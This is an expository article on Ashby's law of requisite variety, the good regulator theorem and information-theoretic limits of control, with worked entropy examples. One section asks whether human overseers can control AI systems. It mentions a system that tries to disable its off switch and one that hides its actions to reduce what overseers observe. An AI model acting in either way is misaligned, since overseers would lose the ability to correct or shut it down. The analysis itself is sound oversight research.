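# The law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem

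## Regulation, entropy and models: the terms needed

The law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem are two results about regulation, which means keeping an outcome steady or acceptable while the surroundings vary. W. Ross Ashby stated the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under the law, the number of different responses available to a regulator limits how far it can reduce variation in an outcome. The theorem comes from Conant and Ashby's paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). People usually quote the title without the proof, and whether the proof supports the title is disputed.

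Conant and Ashby illustrate regulation with a hunter shooting at a pheasant in flight. The bird's angle of approach, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture can all vary. Together they make up the disturbance, D, which is whatever varies outside the regulator's control and tends to change the result. The system state, S, is the state of the regulated system when the regulator acts, here the motion of the bird and gun. The response, R, is the regulator's action. Conant and Ashby place the regulator inside the hunter's brain, so the gun counts as part of the system. The system state and response jointly determine the outcome, Z. The acceptable outcomes form the goal set, G, which here contains the events in which the shot hits the bird.

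An airport control tower fits the same scheme. Snow, shifting demand and mechanical emergencies are the disturbances. The system state includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. The responses are events in the tower, and the outcomes are everything that may happen at the airport, good or bad.

Conant and Ashby took these five variables from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), and Ashby had already matched his own terms to Sommerhoff's in 1956. Three mappings make the scheme exact. The mapping φ gives the system state that each disturbance produces, ρ gives the response that goes with each disturbance, and ψ takes a state and a response and gives the outcome. The regulator is a good one for the goal set G when

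ψ(φ(d), ρ(d)) lies in G, for every disturbance d.

Nothing here has to be linear, continuous or even numerical. The regulator chooses only its responses and cannot change ψ. Ashby called the corresponding table in his own version "the hard external world".

### Ashby, Conant and cybernetics

Cybernetics was meant to be a general theory of purposeful systems. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named the field, defined it as the science of "control and communication, in the animal and the machine". Between 1946 and 1953, the ten Macy Conferences brought together engineers, neurophysiologists and anthropologists who hoped for one theory of regulation that would cover organisms, machines and economies. Ashby wanted to study how systems behave, regardless of what they are made of, and his subject was all possible machines, including those nobody had built.

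Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester. In 1948 he built the homeostat, a machine that returned to equilibrium after a disturbance. He explained in the preface to his 1956 book that he wanted to know what principles apply when one tries to restore normal function to a patient "of fearful complexity". In 1960 he moved to the University of Illinois, where Heinz von Foerster had founded the Biological Computer Laboratory two years earlier. The university describes the laboratory as an international centre of cybernetics until it closed in 1976. Roger Conant worked in information engineering at the university's Chicago campus, and in 1969 he published a study of the information that regulation requires.

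Most work from the cybernetic programme has few readers now, but these two results are still read. A complexity journal reprinted Ashby's 1968 essay on the law with a new introduction, *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*. A recent anthology of foundational papers in complexity science includes the 1970 paper, with a commentary by the physicist James Crutchfield. In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield presents today's complex-systems research as reviving and extending Wiener's project.

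Both results must have lasted partly because they are mathematical. Ashby pointed out that his law "owes nothing to experiment". It rules out certain arrangements of a table, much as arithmetic rules out forming a square from three objects, so no new device can overturn it. The 1970 title probably helped too, because it states a very large claim in one sentence and is easy to cite without the assumptions.

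In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle. Under its conditions, a feedback controller that reliably cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, restated the 1970 good regulator theorem and added conditions under which a regulator must store information about the system. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that, in a certain class of environments, one can recover a predictive model of the environment from the choices of any agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals there.

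### Entropy and mutual information

The simplest way to measure variation is to count. The variety of a variable is the number of distinguishable values it can take, or the logarithm of that number. A tower that can issue eight different instructions has a variety of eight, or three bits. Counting gives a value that turns up once a year the same weight as one that turns up every minute. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in his 1948 theory of communication, takes the probabilities into account:

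H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over all the values z that Z can take.

For a fair coin each face has probability 0.5, and the formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten it gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.469 bits. The biased coin still has a variety of two, but its results are less spread out. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of zero.

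Conant and Ashby called regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is as small as possible. They also considered testing whether every outcome falls in the goal set, or whether the outcomes have a small root-mean-square value on some numerical scale. They chose entropy because it also works when one can only classify the outcomes, such as the species of fish that a trawler catches. However, entropy depends on how scattered the outcomes are, not on which outcomes occur. If the only outcomes are hit and miss, a hunter who misses every bird has H(Z) = 0, the same as a hunter who never misses.

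Two further quantities describe how variables hang together, and an example of Shannon's that Ashby worked through shows both. A line carries a stream of 0s and 1s, and noise corrupts one symbol in a hundred. One can think of the symbol sent and the symbol received as two correlated coins, with these probabilities for each combination:

| | Received 0 | Received 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent 0 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
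| Sent 1 | 0.005 | 0.495 |

Each coin on its own is fair and has an entropy of 1 bit. Two independent fair coins would have 2 bits between them. For this pair, the entropy formula applied to the four entries in the table gives only 1.081 bits. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, about one variable once the other is known:

H(sent | received) = H(sent, received) − H(received) = 1.081 − 1.000 = 0.081 bits.

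Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty that the observation brought about:

I(sent; received) = H(sent) − H(sent | received) = 1.000 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits.

A line with one per cent of errors loses about eight per cent of the information. Ashby explained why the error rate would be a bad measure of this loss. If the wire is cut and the recipient tosses a coin for each symbol, about half of the symbols will still be right, although the mutual information is zero.

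Ashby also judged regulators by how little information they let through. He imagined testing two water-baths for a day each against similar disturbances and then comparing their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record tells him nothing about the heat or cold that reached it, so I(D; Z) is close to zero. A small H(Z) guarantees this, because the mutual information between two variables cannot exceed the entropy of either. But I(D; Z) can also be small when H(Z) is large. If a bath's heater switched on and off at random, its temperature might vary widely, yet nobody could learn anything from it about the draughts in the room.

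### Policies, posteriors and causal diagrams

A regulator often sees only part of the system state. On a misty morning, for example, the hunter may make out little more than a dark shape. The observation, X, is what the regulator sees, and its policy is the rule that gives a response for each observation. A deterministic policy gives exactly one response for each observation, while a random policy gives probabilities, written p(R | X). Suppose that the hunter, on seeing a dim shape to the left, fires at once seven times in ten and otherwise waits. The response then has an entropy of 0.881 bits given that observation. Under a deterministic policy, the entropy would be zero for every observation, so H(R | X) would be zero.

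A deterministic policy is a random policy in which every probability is zero or one. Conant and Ashby describe a regulator by p(R | S), where the response depends on the system state itself. This in effect assumes that the regulator observes the whole state.

When the observation reveals less than that, the regulator can still draw conclusions from it. In the simplest case, the noisy line, the symbol sent is the system state and the symbol received is the observation. Before anything arrives, the probability that the sender chose a 1 is 0.5. After a 1 arrives, it is 0.495 / 0.500 = 0.99. The posterior is the probability distribution over system states given what the regulator has observed, here 0.99 for a 1 and 0.01 for a 0. Its entropy is 0.081 bits, which matches the conditional entropy found above because conditional entropy is the average entropy of the posterior over all possible observations.

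None of these quantities shows what causes what. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and Ashby noted that one can calculate all the entropies without any regard to how the variables are related causally. A causal diagram adds the direction. It has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second. For the pheasant, and for regulation in which the regulator gets its information from the source of the disturbance, the arrows run

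D → S → Z and D → R → Z.

Conant and Ashby also consider a regulator that learns of the disturbance only through its effect on the system. The arrow into R then starts from S:

D → S → R → Z, with a further arrow from S to Z.

If the regulator observes the system imperfectly, S → R becomes S → X → R, where X is the observation. Neither diagram has an arrow directly from the disturbance D to the outcome Z, so the disturbance can affect the outcome only through the system state or the response.

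### Three meanings of "model"

Conant and Ashby define regulation with little trouble but find "model" harder to define. They start with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, with every length shrunk about a hundredfold, and then change the example gradually. A relief model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights, Mercator's projection distorts distances, and a subway map preserves only the connections. They also count as a model a flow of electrons through conducting sheets that reproduces, in real time, the movement of underground water in Arizona. They find no natural boundary in this series between models and other things.

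Mathematics has stricter terms for likeness. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves structure but may merge distinct states, and an isomorphism merges none. Conant and Ashby found that these terms also have many versions outside group theory. They acknowledged that it might therefore seem possible to "make practically any assertion one likes", including the one in their title, and make it true by adjusting the definitions. They responded by singling out one version that they thought worth stating.

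The results on regulators require distinguishing three meanings of "model". In the weakest sense, a model is a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's. For example, a control tower gives one instruction for each state of the traffic, though different states may share an instruction. A printed list of rules would be enough to produce such a mapping.

"Model" can also mean stored information about the system. If air traffic controllers note which aircraft are waiting and how much fuel each has left, their record has positive mutual information with the actual traffic. One can measure this information in bits, including how much of it remains when the controllers act. Storing information does not imply using it, since the same record would contain just as many bits if it were locked in a drawer.

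The most demanding meaning is a mechanism that predicts the system. Given the present traffic and a proposed instruction, it produces the positions of the aircraft ten minutes later. Among the definitions that Conant and Ashby review is one from the theory of automata, due to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, that makes this exact. Let δ(s, i) be the state to which the real system moves from state s under input i, and let δ′ be the corresponding rule for a second machine. The second machine follows the first if there are mappings h₁ for states and h₂ for inputs such that

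h₁(δ(s, i)) = δ′(h₁(s), h₂(i)), for every s and i.

Letting the real system take its step and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and letting the second machine take the step. The full definition also imposes a matching condition on the outputs. The term "world model", common in AI research, has this predictive meaning. It refers to information held by an agent that is sufficient to predict how its environment changes under its actions.

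## The law of requisite variety

Ashby's law does without any notion of a model. One can prove its simplest form by counting the cells of a table.

### A game on a table

Ashby presents regulation as a game between two players, D and R. D chooses a row of a table, then R sees the row and chooses a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome. R wins if the outcome is *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
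|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With this table R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force b every time, or c. In regulation, the rows are the disturbances, the columns are the responses, and the table is the part of the world the regulator cannot change. The table omits the system state because each disturbance produces exactly one state.

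Ashby considers only tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column, because very little can be concluded about a table with arbitrary entries. With this restriction, if the regulator never changes its response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes, so the outcomes have as much variety as the disturbances.

A slightly larger example is a dial with six marks in a circle, a to f. One of six disturbances moves the pointer. Disturbance 1 leaves it at a, 2 at b, and so on through 6 at f. The regulator can leave the pointer there (α), turn it back one mark (β) or turn it back two (γ). One mark back from a is f.

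| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | f | e |
| 2 | b | a | f |
| 3 | c | b | a |
| 4 | d | c | b |
| 5 | e | d | c |
| 6 | f | e | d |

If the regulator answers 1, 2 and 3 with α, β and γ, the pointer ends at a each time. If it answers 4, 5 and 6 in the same way, the pointer ends at d. That leaves two outcomes, and no policy can leave only one. To see why, take any outcome, say a. It appears at most once in each column, so three columns contain it at most three times. It can therefore be the outcome for at most three disturbances, and six disturbances need at least two outcomes. The same argument works for any table without repeats:

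number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction. With V for variety in bits,

V(Z) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

This is the law of requisite variety. In Ashby's words, "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D".

People often state the law more strongly than this. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), for example, says an active controller must contain as much variety as the thing it controls, so ten states need ten responses. That follows only if a single outcome is acceptable. If the goal set contains g outcomes, the proof requires only 1/g as many responses as disturbances. The dial's regulator has half as many responses as disturbances, and it never fails if a and d are both acceptable.

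### The proof from entropies

Counting ignores how often each disturbance occurs and how the response depends on it. Ashby's second proof takes both into account. The ban on repeats becomes the condition

H(Z | R) ≥ H(D | R).

Once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. In a table without repeats, the two uncertainties are equal because, for a known response, each outcome comes from exactly one disturbance.

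The proof begins with the joint entropy of the disturbance and the response, which one can split in two ways:

H(D) + H(R | D) = H(R) + H(D | R).

By the condition, replacing H(D | R) with H(Z | R) can only make the right-hand side larger:

H(D) + H(R | D) ≤ H(R) + H(Z | R).

The right-hand side is now the joint entropy of the response and the outcome. A joint entropy never exceeds the sum of the separate entropies, so

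H(D) + H(R | D) ≤ H(R) + H(Z).

Subtracting H(R) from both sides gives the law in its entropy form:

H(Z) ≥ H(D) + H(R | D) − H(R).

(Electronic copies of the book have a slip in the last line, where the conditional entropy of the outcome stands in place of that of the response.) Since H(R) − H(R | D) is the mutual information between disturbance and response, one can also write the law as

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − I(D; R).

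Suppose the dial's six disturbances are equally likely. Then H(D) = log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits. Three responses have an entropy of at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and I(D; R) cannot be larger than that, so at least 2.585 − 1.585 = 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome must remain. The policy described above leaves exactly 1 bit, since the pointer ends half the time at *a* and half the time at *d*.

Other policies on the same dial do worse:

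| Policy | H(R) | H(R given D) | I(D; R) | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always α | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.585 |
| α, β or γ at random | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | 2.585 |
| α for odd disturbances, β for even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.585 |
| α, β, γ for 1, 2, 3 and again for 4, 5, 6 | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 | 1 |

The number of responses available to a regulator only sets an upper limit on the mutual information, I(D; R). The random regulator uses the same three responses as the best one, also equally often, but it achieves nothing because its responses are unrelated to the disturbances. More responses would not help it, nor would they help a regulator that can only distinguish odd disturbances from even ones. Even with sixty responses, that regulator would receive only one bit of information about the disturbance, so I(D; R) could not exceed one bit and at least 1.585 bits would remain in the outcome.

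Ashby put the law in terms of communication, writing that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd later proved a related bound for controllers that reduce the entropy of a physical system.

### Regulating without responding

Ashby left out tables with repeated outcomes because they make the regulator's task too easy to be interesting, but much regulation in nature is easy in this way. A tortoise's shell reduces many different blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. Bark, blubber and the skull work similarly. The law in its simple form covers the opposite extreme, which Ashby illustrated with a fencer without armour who has to watch his opponent and parry each thrust.

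Suppose instead that one response can give the same outcome for up to k disturbances. Each outcome can then appear k times in a column, so it can serve k times as many disturbances as before. The bound weakens to

V(Z) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − log k.

The entropy form changes in the same way. Knowing the response and the outcome now leaves up to log k bits of uncertainty about the disturbance, and

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − I(D; R) − log k.

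For example, a stiffer dial might have three marks, with disturbances 1 and 2 both leaving the pointer at the first mark, 3 and 4 at the second, and 5 and 6 at the third. Now k = 2, and the bound is 2.585 − 1.585 − 1 = 0 bits, so the same three responses can hold the pointer at one mark whatever the disturbance. If the mechanism is so stiff that no disturbance changes the outcome, as with a thick wall, then k = 6 and the bound is zero even for a regulator that does nothing.

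The simple form of the law fails when a response gives the same outcome against more than one disturbance. In one of Ashby's tables, which has five disturbances, response γ gives the outcome a against four of them and response β gives a against the fifth. These two responses are therefore enough to keep the outcome at a against all five disturbances, although the simple form would require at least three outcomes (five divided by two, rounded up).

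The term log k can be as large as the variety of the disturbance, and it depends on the system being regulated, not on the regulator. Anyone who applies the law therefore has to check first whether different disturbances would always produce different outcomes if the regulator's response were fixed.

### Shannon's correction channel

In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958), Ashby wrote that he had found the law while studying regulation in biology and only afterwards saw its relation to Theorem 10 in Shannon's theory of communication. That theorem concerns a message that arrives with errors and a second channel that carries corrections. The amount of noise the corrections can remove is limited to the amount of information the second channel carries.

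On the noisy line described earlier, 0.081 bits of uncertainty remain about each symbol sent. Someone who can see both ends of the line must therefore send at least 81 bits of corrections per thousand symbols for the recipient to recover the message.

Ashby matched Shannon's noise to the disturbance and Shannon's correction channel to the regulator. The message corresponds to the outcome the regulator is meant to maintain, which is constant and so has zero entropy. On the six-mark dial, the disturbance adds 2.585 bits of noise to the constant message "a", and the regulator can carry 1.585 bits of corrections, so one bit of noise gets through.

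*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) treats Ashby's law as a generalisation of Shannon's theorem, but this is accurate for only half of the theorem. Shannon also proved that a correction channel of sufficient capacity can remove practically all the errors if the sender may encode the corrections in long blocks. Ashby's law has no equivalent guarantee, because a regulator is limited to the outcomes in the table. On the dial, two outcomes are enough to satisfy the law, but no policy can keep the pointer within a and b, because the rows for disturbances 5 and 6 contain neither letter.

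Ashby set exercises in which the reader compares the capacity a regulator has with the capacity it needs. In one, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes from ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the ten million he needs. The general can dictate 500 bits of orders a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day, so even with perfect intelligence he could not answer every manoeuvre with its own order. He might not have to. If the order to hold a river bank defeats a thousand different manoeuvres equally well, the table has repeats and the shortfall may not matter.

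### Objections to the law

Ashby conceded that in simple cases the law is "intuitively obvious and hardly deserving statement". For instance, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in exposure and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Ashby thought the law would be more useful for systems too large for intuition. He calculated that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, amounted as regulation to "just 1 man-power".

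He added that the future would have to test this claim, which is odd because the law does not depend on experiment. Experience can test only whether the law's premises fit a given case, and they fit a dictator poorly. Officials who carry out his orders also respond to local events on their own initiative, and a single threat may have the same effect in a thousand towns. The figure of one man-power comes from counting only the dictator as the regulator.

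The entropy form is a better answer to the charge of triviality. It shows that a camera with twenty settings, used at random, gives results no more uniform than a camera with one, which is not obvious from the photographer's case. The law also shows that such a camera lacks information about the subject.

Another objection is that variety depends on which distinctions an observer draws. Suppose the marks a and d on the dial are painted red, b and e green, and c and f blue. Under the best policy, an observer who reads the letters is left with one bit of uncertainty, while one who notes only the colours sees red every time and calls the regulation perfect. Both are right, because ignoring the letters introduces repeats into the columns, with k = 2, which lowers the bound by exactly one bit.

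Ashby insisted that variety depends on the distinctions an observer makes. He held that a very large system has no unique behaviour apart from a given observer. He described a five-state machine that always ends in a cycle, but never does in a simplified two-state description. The inequality holds for any set of distinctions used consistently throughout the calculation. In regulation, the goal narrows the choice of distinctions, because someone has to say which outcomes are acceptable before anything can count as a success. But an economy or an AI system has no definite variety until someone has listed the differences that matter.

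Counting disturbances and responses also leaves out their scale. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) criticizes this omission, arguing that living things face stresses on several scales, so a regulator needs responses of the right scale as well as enough of them. A village with a hundred ways of deploying buckets still cannot stop a river from flooding. Ashby's table does represent this, since every cell in the row for a great flood will contain a bad outcome, but reducing the table to its number of rows and columns loses that information.

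The law does not specify how to regulate. Ashby compared its use to Ronald Fisher's contribution to statistics. Before Fisher, people assumed that a cleverer statistician could always extract more information from the same data. Fisher showed that there was a maximum, and the statistician's job became getting close to it. Ashby wanted regulators to think the same way. If a regulator's capacity is too small, one can enlarge it, accept a lower standard, or look for constraints, which are dependencies that make the real variety of the disturbance smaller than it seemed.

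Repetition is the constraint Ashby worked out most fully. A water-bath might face 400 events in a year, each of them a cold draught, sunshine or the immersion of a cold object. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of events, a variety of about 634 bits, and the bath's responses over the year need just as much variety. A machine with three rules, one for each kind of event, can supply them all. There are only 27 ways to assign one of three responses to each kind of event, so choosing the right set of rules takes less than five bits. A regulator can thus produce far more variety than its designer had to put into it.

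### Beer's management cybernetics

The British management theorist Stafford Beer applied the law to organisations. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* summarises his view that an organisation needs enough variety to be viable. Staff, customers and markets can surprise managers in far more ways than managers can respond. Management cybernetics offers two remedies. "Attenuators" reduce the variety that reaches management, and "amplifiers" increase the variety of management's responses. The blog Open Thinkering, which draws on teaching material from the Open University, applies both terms to running software teams.

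Attenuation can mean reducing the variety of disturbances or reducing the information the regulator receives about them, and these have opposite effects on the bound. A firm that replaces individually negotiated contracts with three standard ones reduces the number of problems that can arise, which lowers H(D) and therefore the bound. When directors read a one-page summary instead of the full reports, the firm faces the same problems as before, but the summary lowers the ceiling on I(D; R), which raises the bound. The summary does no harm only if the details it omits would not have changed the directors' response.

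Amplification has a similar limit, because repeating an order more loudly or to more people adds no information. Suppose a hundred shops each face one of the dial's six equally likely problems every day, independently of one another. Together, the problems have an entropy of 258.5 bits. If head office knows every shop's problem but issues a single order, chosen from eight, that all the shops follow exactly, the order carries at most three bits. It sets off a hundred actions, but these cannot carry more information about the problems than the order did, so at least 255.5 bits of variation get through. If each shopkeeper instead looks at the day's problem and chooses between the three responses, the shops can absorb 158.5 bits, which leaves 100. Delegation works here because the shopkeepers use information that the order could not carry.

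This supports Beer's general advice to let people close to a problem deal with it, but not every rule attributed to the law. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* also reports the view that controllers should try to increase an environment's variety when it has too little. The law doesn't justify this, since it sets no upper limit on a regulator's responses, though there may be other good reasons for it. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls applications of the law to management "more art than science", which seems right, since people who apply it this way seldom list disturbances or count responses.

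### Can an overseer regulate an AI system with more variety?

Some writers on AI have concluded from the law that a human overseer cannot keep the outcomes of an AI system's behavior under control. They argue that the system can behave in more ways than the overseer can respond to, so some of that variety must reach the outcomes.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) cautiously applies the law to fleets of AI agents, which are systems that choose their own steps towards a goal. An audit happens once, while the agents keep producing new behaviour, so it cannot be the only form of oversight. The paper presents this as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, uses the law to explain why human review breaks down at the speed and scale of agents' work.

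*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest published treatment of the law. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and lists requisite variety as one of four requirements for control. The paper distinguishes what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do (its effective variety), and applies the law to effective variety. A heating system that could warm the room in a blizzard fails if its settings never let it run at full power. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year also fails, because it lacks variety in time.

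This distinction agrees with the entropy form, in which unused responses add no variety. However, Chin and colleagues also treat heating power as variety, whereas Ashby's variety is the number of distinguishable values. A weak heater with a thousand settings has high variety in his sense but still leaves the room cold.

The pessimistic argument depends on the no-repeats premise, which an off switch violates because switching the system off turns every behaviour into the same outcome. In the table, this is a column with the same letter in every row, so k equals the number of possible behaviours and the bound disappears. A strict limit on what the system may access works in much the same way. Whether the switch would work against a system that tries to disable it is a serious question, but the answer depends on what the cells contain, not on how the overseer's variety compares with the system's.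 The outcome "off" must also be acceptable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the case of an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards.

Variety in the outcomes also doesn't measure harm. An AI system that writes a million different programs, all of them correct, produces a very high H(Z), but nobody would want to reduce it. A system that behaves in one way 999,999 times in a million and does something disastrous the remaining time has an entropy of about 0.00002 bits, so by this measure the overseer has almost nothing left to regulate.

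The human also does not have to be the regulator. Ashby described another player, C, who decides which outcome R should aim for. In his three-by-three table, R can force any of the three letters, so C can control the outcome completely without knowing anything about the disturbance. C only has to name a letter, which takes 1.585 bits. Ashby also argued that a regulator can build another regulator with more capacity than its own. *The CASE Framework* recommends this sort of arrangement, in which machines absorb the variety while people set the boundaries and answer for the consequences. Chin and colleagues likewise allow that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

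This solution shifts the difficulty to R's target, because C has complete control only if R aims at the letter that C names. An automated monitor might have ample capacity but pursue some other target, and we could not tell this from the inequality.

The argument is strongest where different behaviours need different corrections and a person must supply each one. A reviewer who approves or rejects one action every ten seconds makes 2,880 decisions in an eight-hour day and so contributes at most 2,880 bits. If the agents take a million actions a day, and each is as likely to need rejecting as approving, the reviewer is much worse off than Ashby's general. In Ashby's game R always sees D's move before replying, but an overseer may not see everything a system does. The overseer's responses cannot carry more information about the system's behaviour than the overseer has observed, so a system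 that hides what it is doing reduces I(D; R) however many responses the overseer has.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) uses evidence from several fields to reach the much broader conclusion that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. His main concern is the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Deriving this conclusion from the law of requisite variety alone would require showing that no single response gives an acceptable outcome against many behaviours at once, and that people cannot build a regulator that is both large enough and aimed at the right target. Neither follows from the system having more variety than its overseer.

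## How much information control requires

Ashby's table has one definite outcome in every cell. In a physical system, the same response to the same state can have different outcomes. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a bound that covers such systems too. Each bit of information that a regulator's response carries about the system lets the regulator remove at most one extra bit of disorder.

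### Acting blind and acting on a measurement

In open-loop control, the regulator acts without measuring the system, like a garden sprinkler on a timer, so the mutual information I(S; R) is zero. In closed-loop control, the regulator takes a measurement first and responds to the reading, like a sprinkler that runs only when a probe detects dry soil, so I(S; R) is positive.

The outcome Z is here the state of the system after the regulator has acted. (Touchette and Lloyd write X, C and X′ for S, R and Z.) The theorem limits how much entropy the regulator can remove:

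H(S) − H(Z) ≤ ΔH_open + I(S; R).

ΔH_open is the most entropy that any available response could remove if it were chosen without observing the system. Choosing at random among responses, again without observing the system, never removes more entropy than using the best single response.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, later gave a short proof. Consider only the occasions on which the regulator gives some particular response r. On those occasions the states have their own distribution, p(s | r), and the regulator treats them all alike. A blind regulator facing a system with that distribution could do exactly the same, so

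H(S | R = r) − H(Z | R = r) ≤ ΔH_open.

Averaging over the responses gives

H(Z | R) ≥ H(S | R) − ΔH_open.

Knowing the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain, so H(Z) is at least as large as H(Z | R). Therefore

H(S) − H(Z) ≤ H(S) − H(S | R) + ΔH_open,

and H(S) − H(S | R) is the mutual information I(S; R).

If the outcome does not depend on chance, ΔH_open equals the log k term in Ashby's bound for tables with repeats. The inequality is then Ashby's bound with the system state in place of the disturbance.

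### Setting a random bit to 0

Touchette and Lloyd's main example is a single bit, which the regulator can leave alone or flip. Suppose the bit starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, so H(S) = 1. Neither response merges the two states, so ΔH_open = 0 and the regulator can remove at most as much entropy as it has information about the bit.

With a perfect sensor, the regulator leaves every 0 alone and flips every 1, so the bit always ends at 0. If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the regulator flips a 0 or leaves a 1 in those cases, and the bit ends at 1. The outcome then has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The sensor supplied 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information, and the regulator removed exactly that much entropy.

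| Sensor | I(S; R) | Entropy removed | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| Wrong 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The entropy of zero in the last row is correct, because a sensor that is always wrong makes the regulator flip every 0 and leave every 1, so the bit always ends at 1. The entropy is also zero for the hunter who misses every bird.

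### When looking is unnecessary, and when it is indispensable

If the regulator gains a third response, a reset button that sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before, it can remove the full bit of entropy without a sensor by pressing the button every time. In the theorem, this raises ΔH_open from 0 to 1 bit. Similarly, a person can wipe a whiteboard without reading it first.

Summaries of the theorem sometimes omit this term. For example, *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) gives the mutual information alone as the limit on entropy reduction, but the reset button is a counterexample.

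Touchette and Lloyd point out, using Landauer's principle on the thermodynamics of erasing information, that entropy removed from a system without observing it must reappear in the regulator or its surroundings. Pressing the button therefore produces heat and wear, but it requires no knowledge of the system.

Chaotic systems are the opposite case. Touchette and Lloyd consider the logistic map, a one-line equation whose successive values can vary erratically. The regulator can only slightly adjust one of the equation's parameters, and every adjustment it may use still stretches small differences. Suppose that even the adjustment that stretches them least doubles the width of the interval in which the value might lie. Under a blind regulator, uncertainty then grows by at least one bit at each step, so ΔH_open is −1. To hold the value within a fixed interval, the regulator must obtain at least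 one bit of information at every step, for example by finding out which half of the interval the value is in.

Holding a chaotic system steady takes many measurements, but *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) points out that the theorem covers a single round of measuring and acting. Adding up I(S; R) over many rounds would count some information twice, because a new reading may repeat what earlier ones revealed. Touchette and Lloyd therefore count only the information that is new given the regulator's past responses, and derive a version of the bound for rates.

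### What a bit is worth

A regulator can easily reduce entropy by less than the information it receives. Suppose a room's temperature varies around the target with a variance of 1, and the thermometer's error also has a variance of 1, both following bell curves. By the standard formula for such a sensor, a reading supplies ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits. If the regulator corrects for the whole reading, it cancels the room's deviation but replaces it with the thermometer's error, so the variance is still 1. If it corrects for half the reading, the variance falls to 0.5 and the entropy by 0.5 bits, which is the most the theorem allows. Touchette and Lloyd's general rule is that the best fraction to correct is the variance of the state divided by the combined variance of state and sensor error.

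Observing one bit can sometimes appear to reduce entropy by far more than one bit. Suppose that a tape holds 101 random bits and the regulator may name one digit, 0 or 1. If the digit matches the first bit on the tape, the machine clears the whole tape to 0s. Otherwise the tape stays as it is. A regulator that reads only the first bit succeeds every time and removes all 101 bits of entropy. A regulator that reads nothing succeeds half the time and removes about 50 bits, so observing one bit seems to remove about 51 more.

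This doesn't break the theorem, because ΔH_open is the most a blind regulator can remove from any starting distribution, even one it never meets. If the tape always began with 1 and the other 100 bits were random, a regulator that named 1 without looking would remove 100 bits. So ΔH_open is 100, and 100 + 1 = 101. The proof needs this broad definition because the distribution of states behind a particular response can be quite different from the overall distribution. For example, once the regulator has named 1, the first bit on the tape is certain to be 1.

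John Wentworth had asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. In the LessWrong post *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) answered "arbitrarily many", using a rule of this kind. This is compatible with the theorem, but it makes "one bit for one bit" a poor guide to a measurement's practical value. Someone deciding whether to buy a sensor wants to compare acting with it and acting without it in the same situation, and that difference is not limited to one bit of optimization per bit of observation.

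### Does mutual information amount to a model?

Rearranging the inequality gives the least information a successful regulator can have:

I(S; R) ≥ H(S) − H(Z) − ΔH_open.

If a regulator removes three bits of entropy from a system where no blind response could remove more than one, its responses must carry at least two bits of information about the system's state. This makes the theorem a selection theorem, a result about what any agent that performs well enough must be like. It bears on the question in AI alignment of whether a system's success at steering its surroundings shows that it models them. The proof doesn't require the regulator to be the best possible, so the theorem applies to regulators of any quality.

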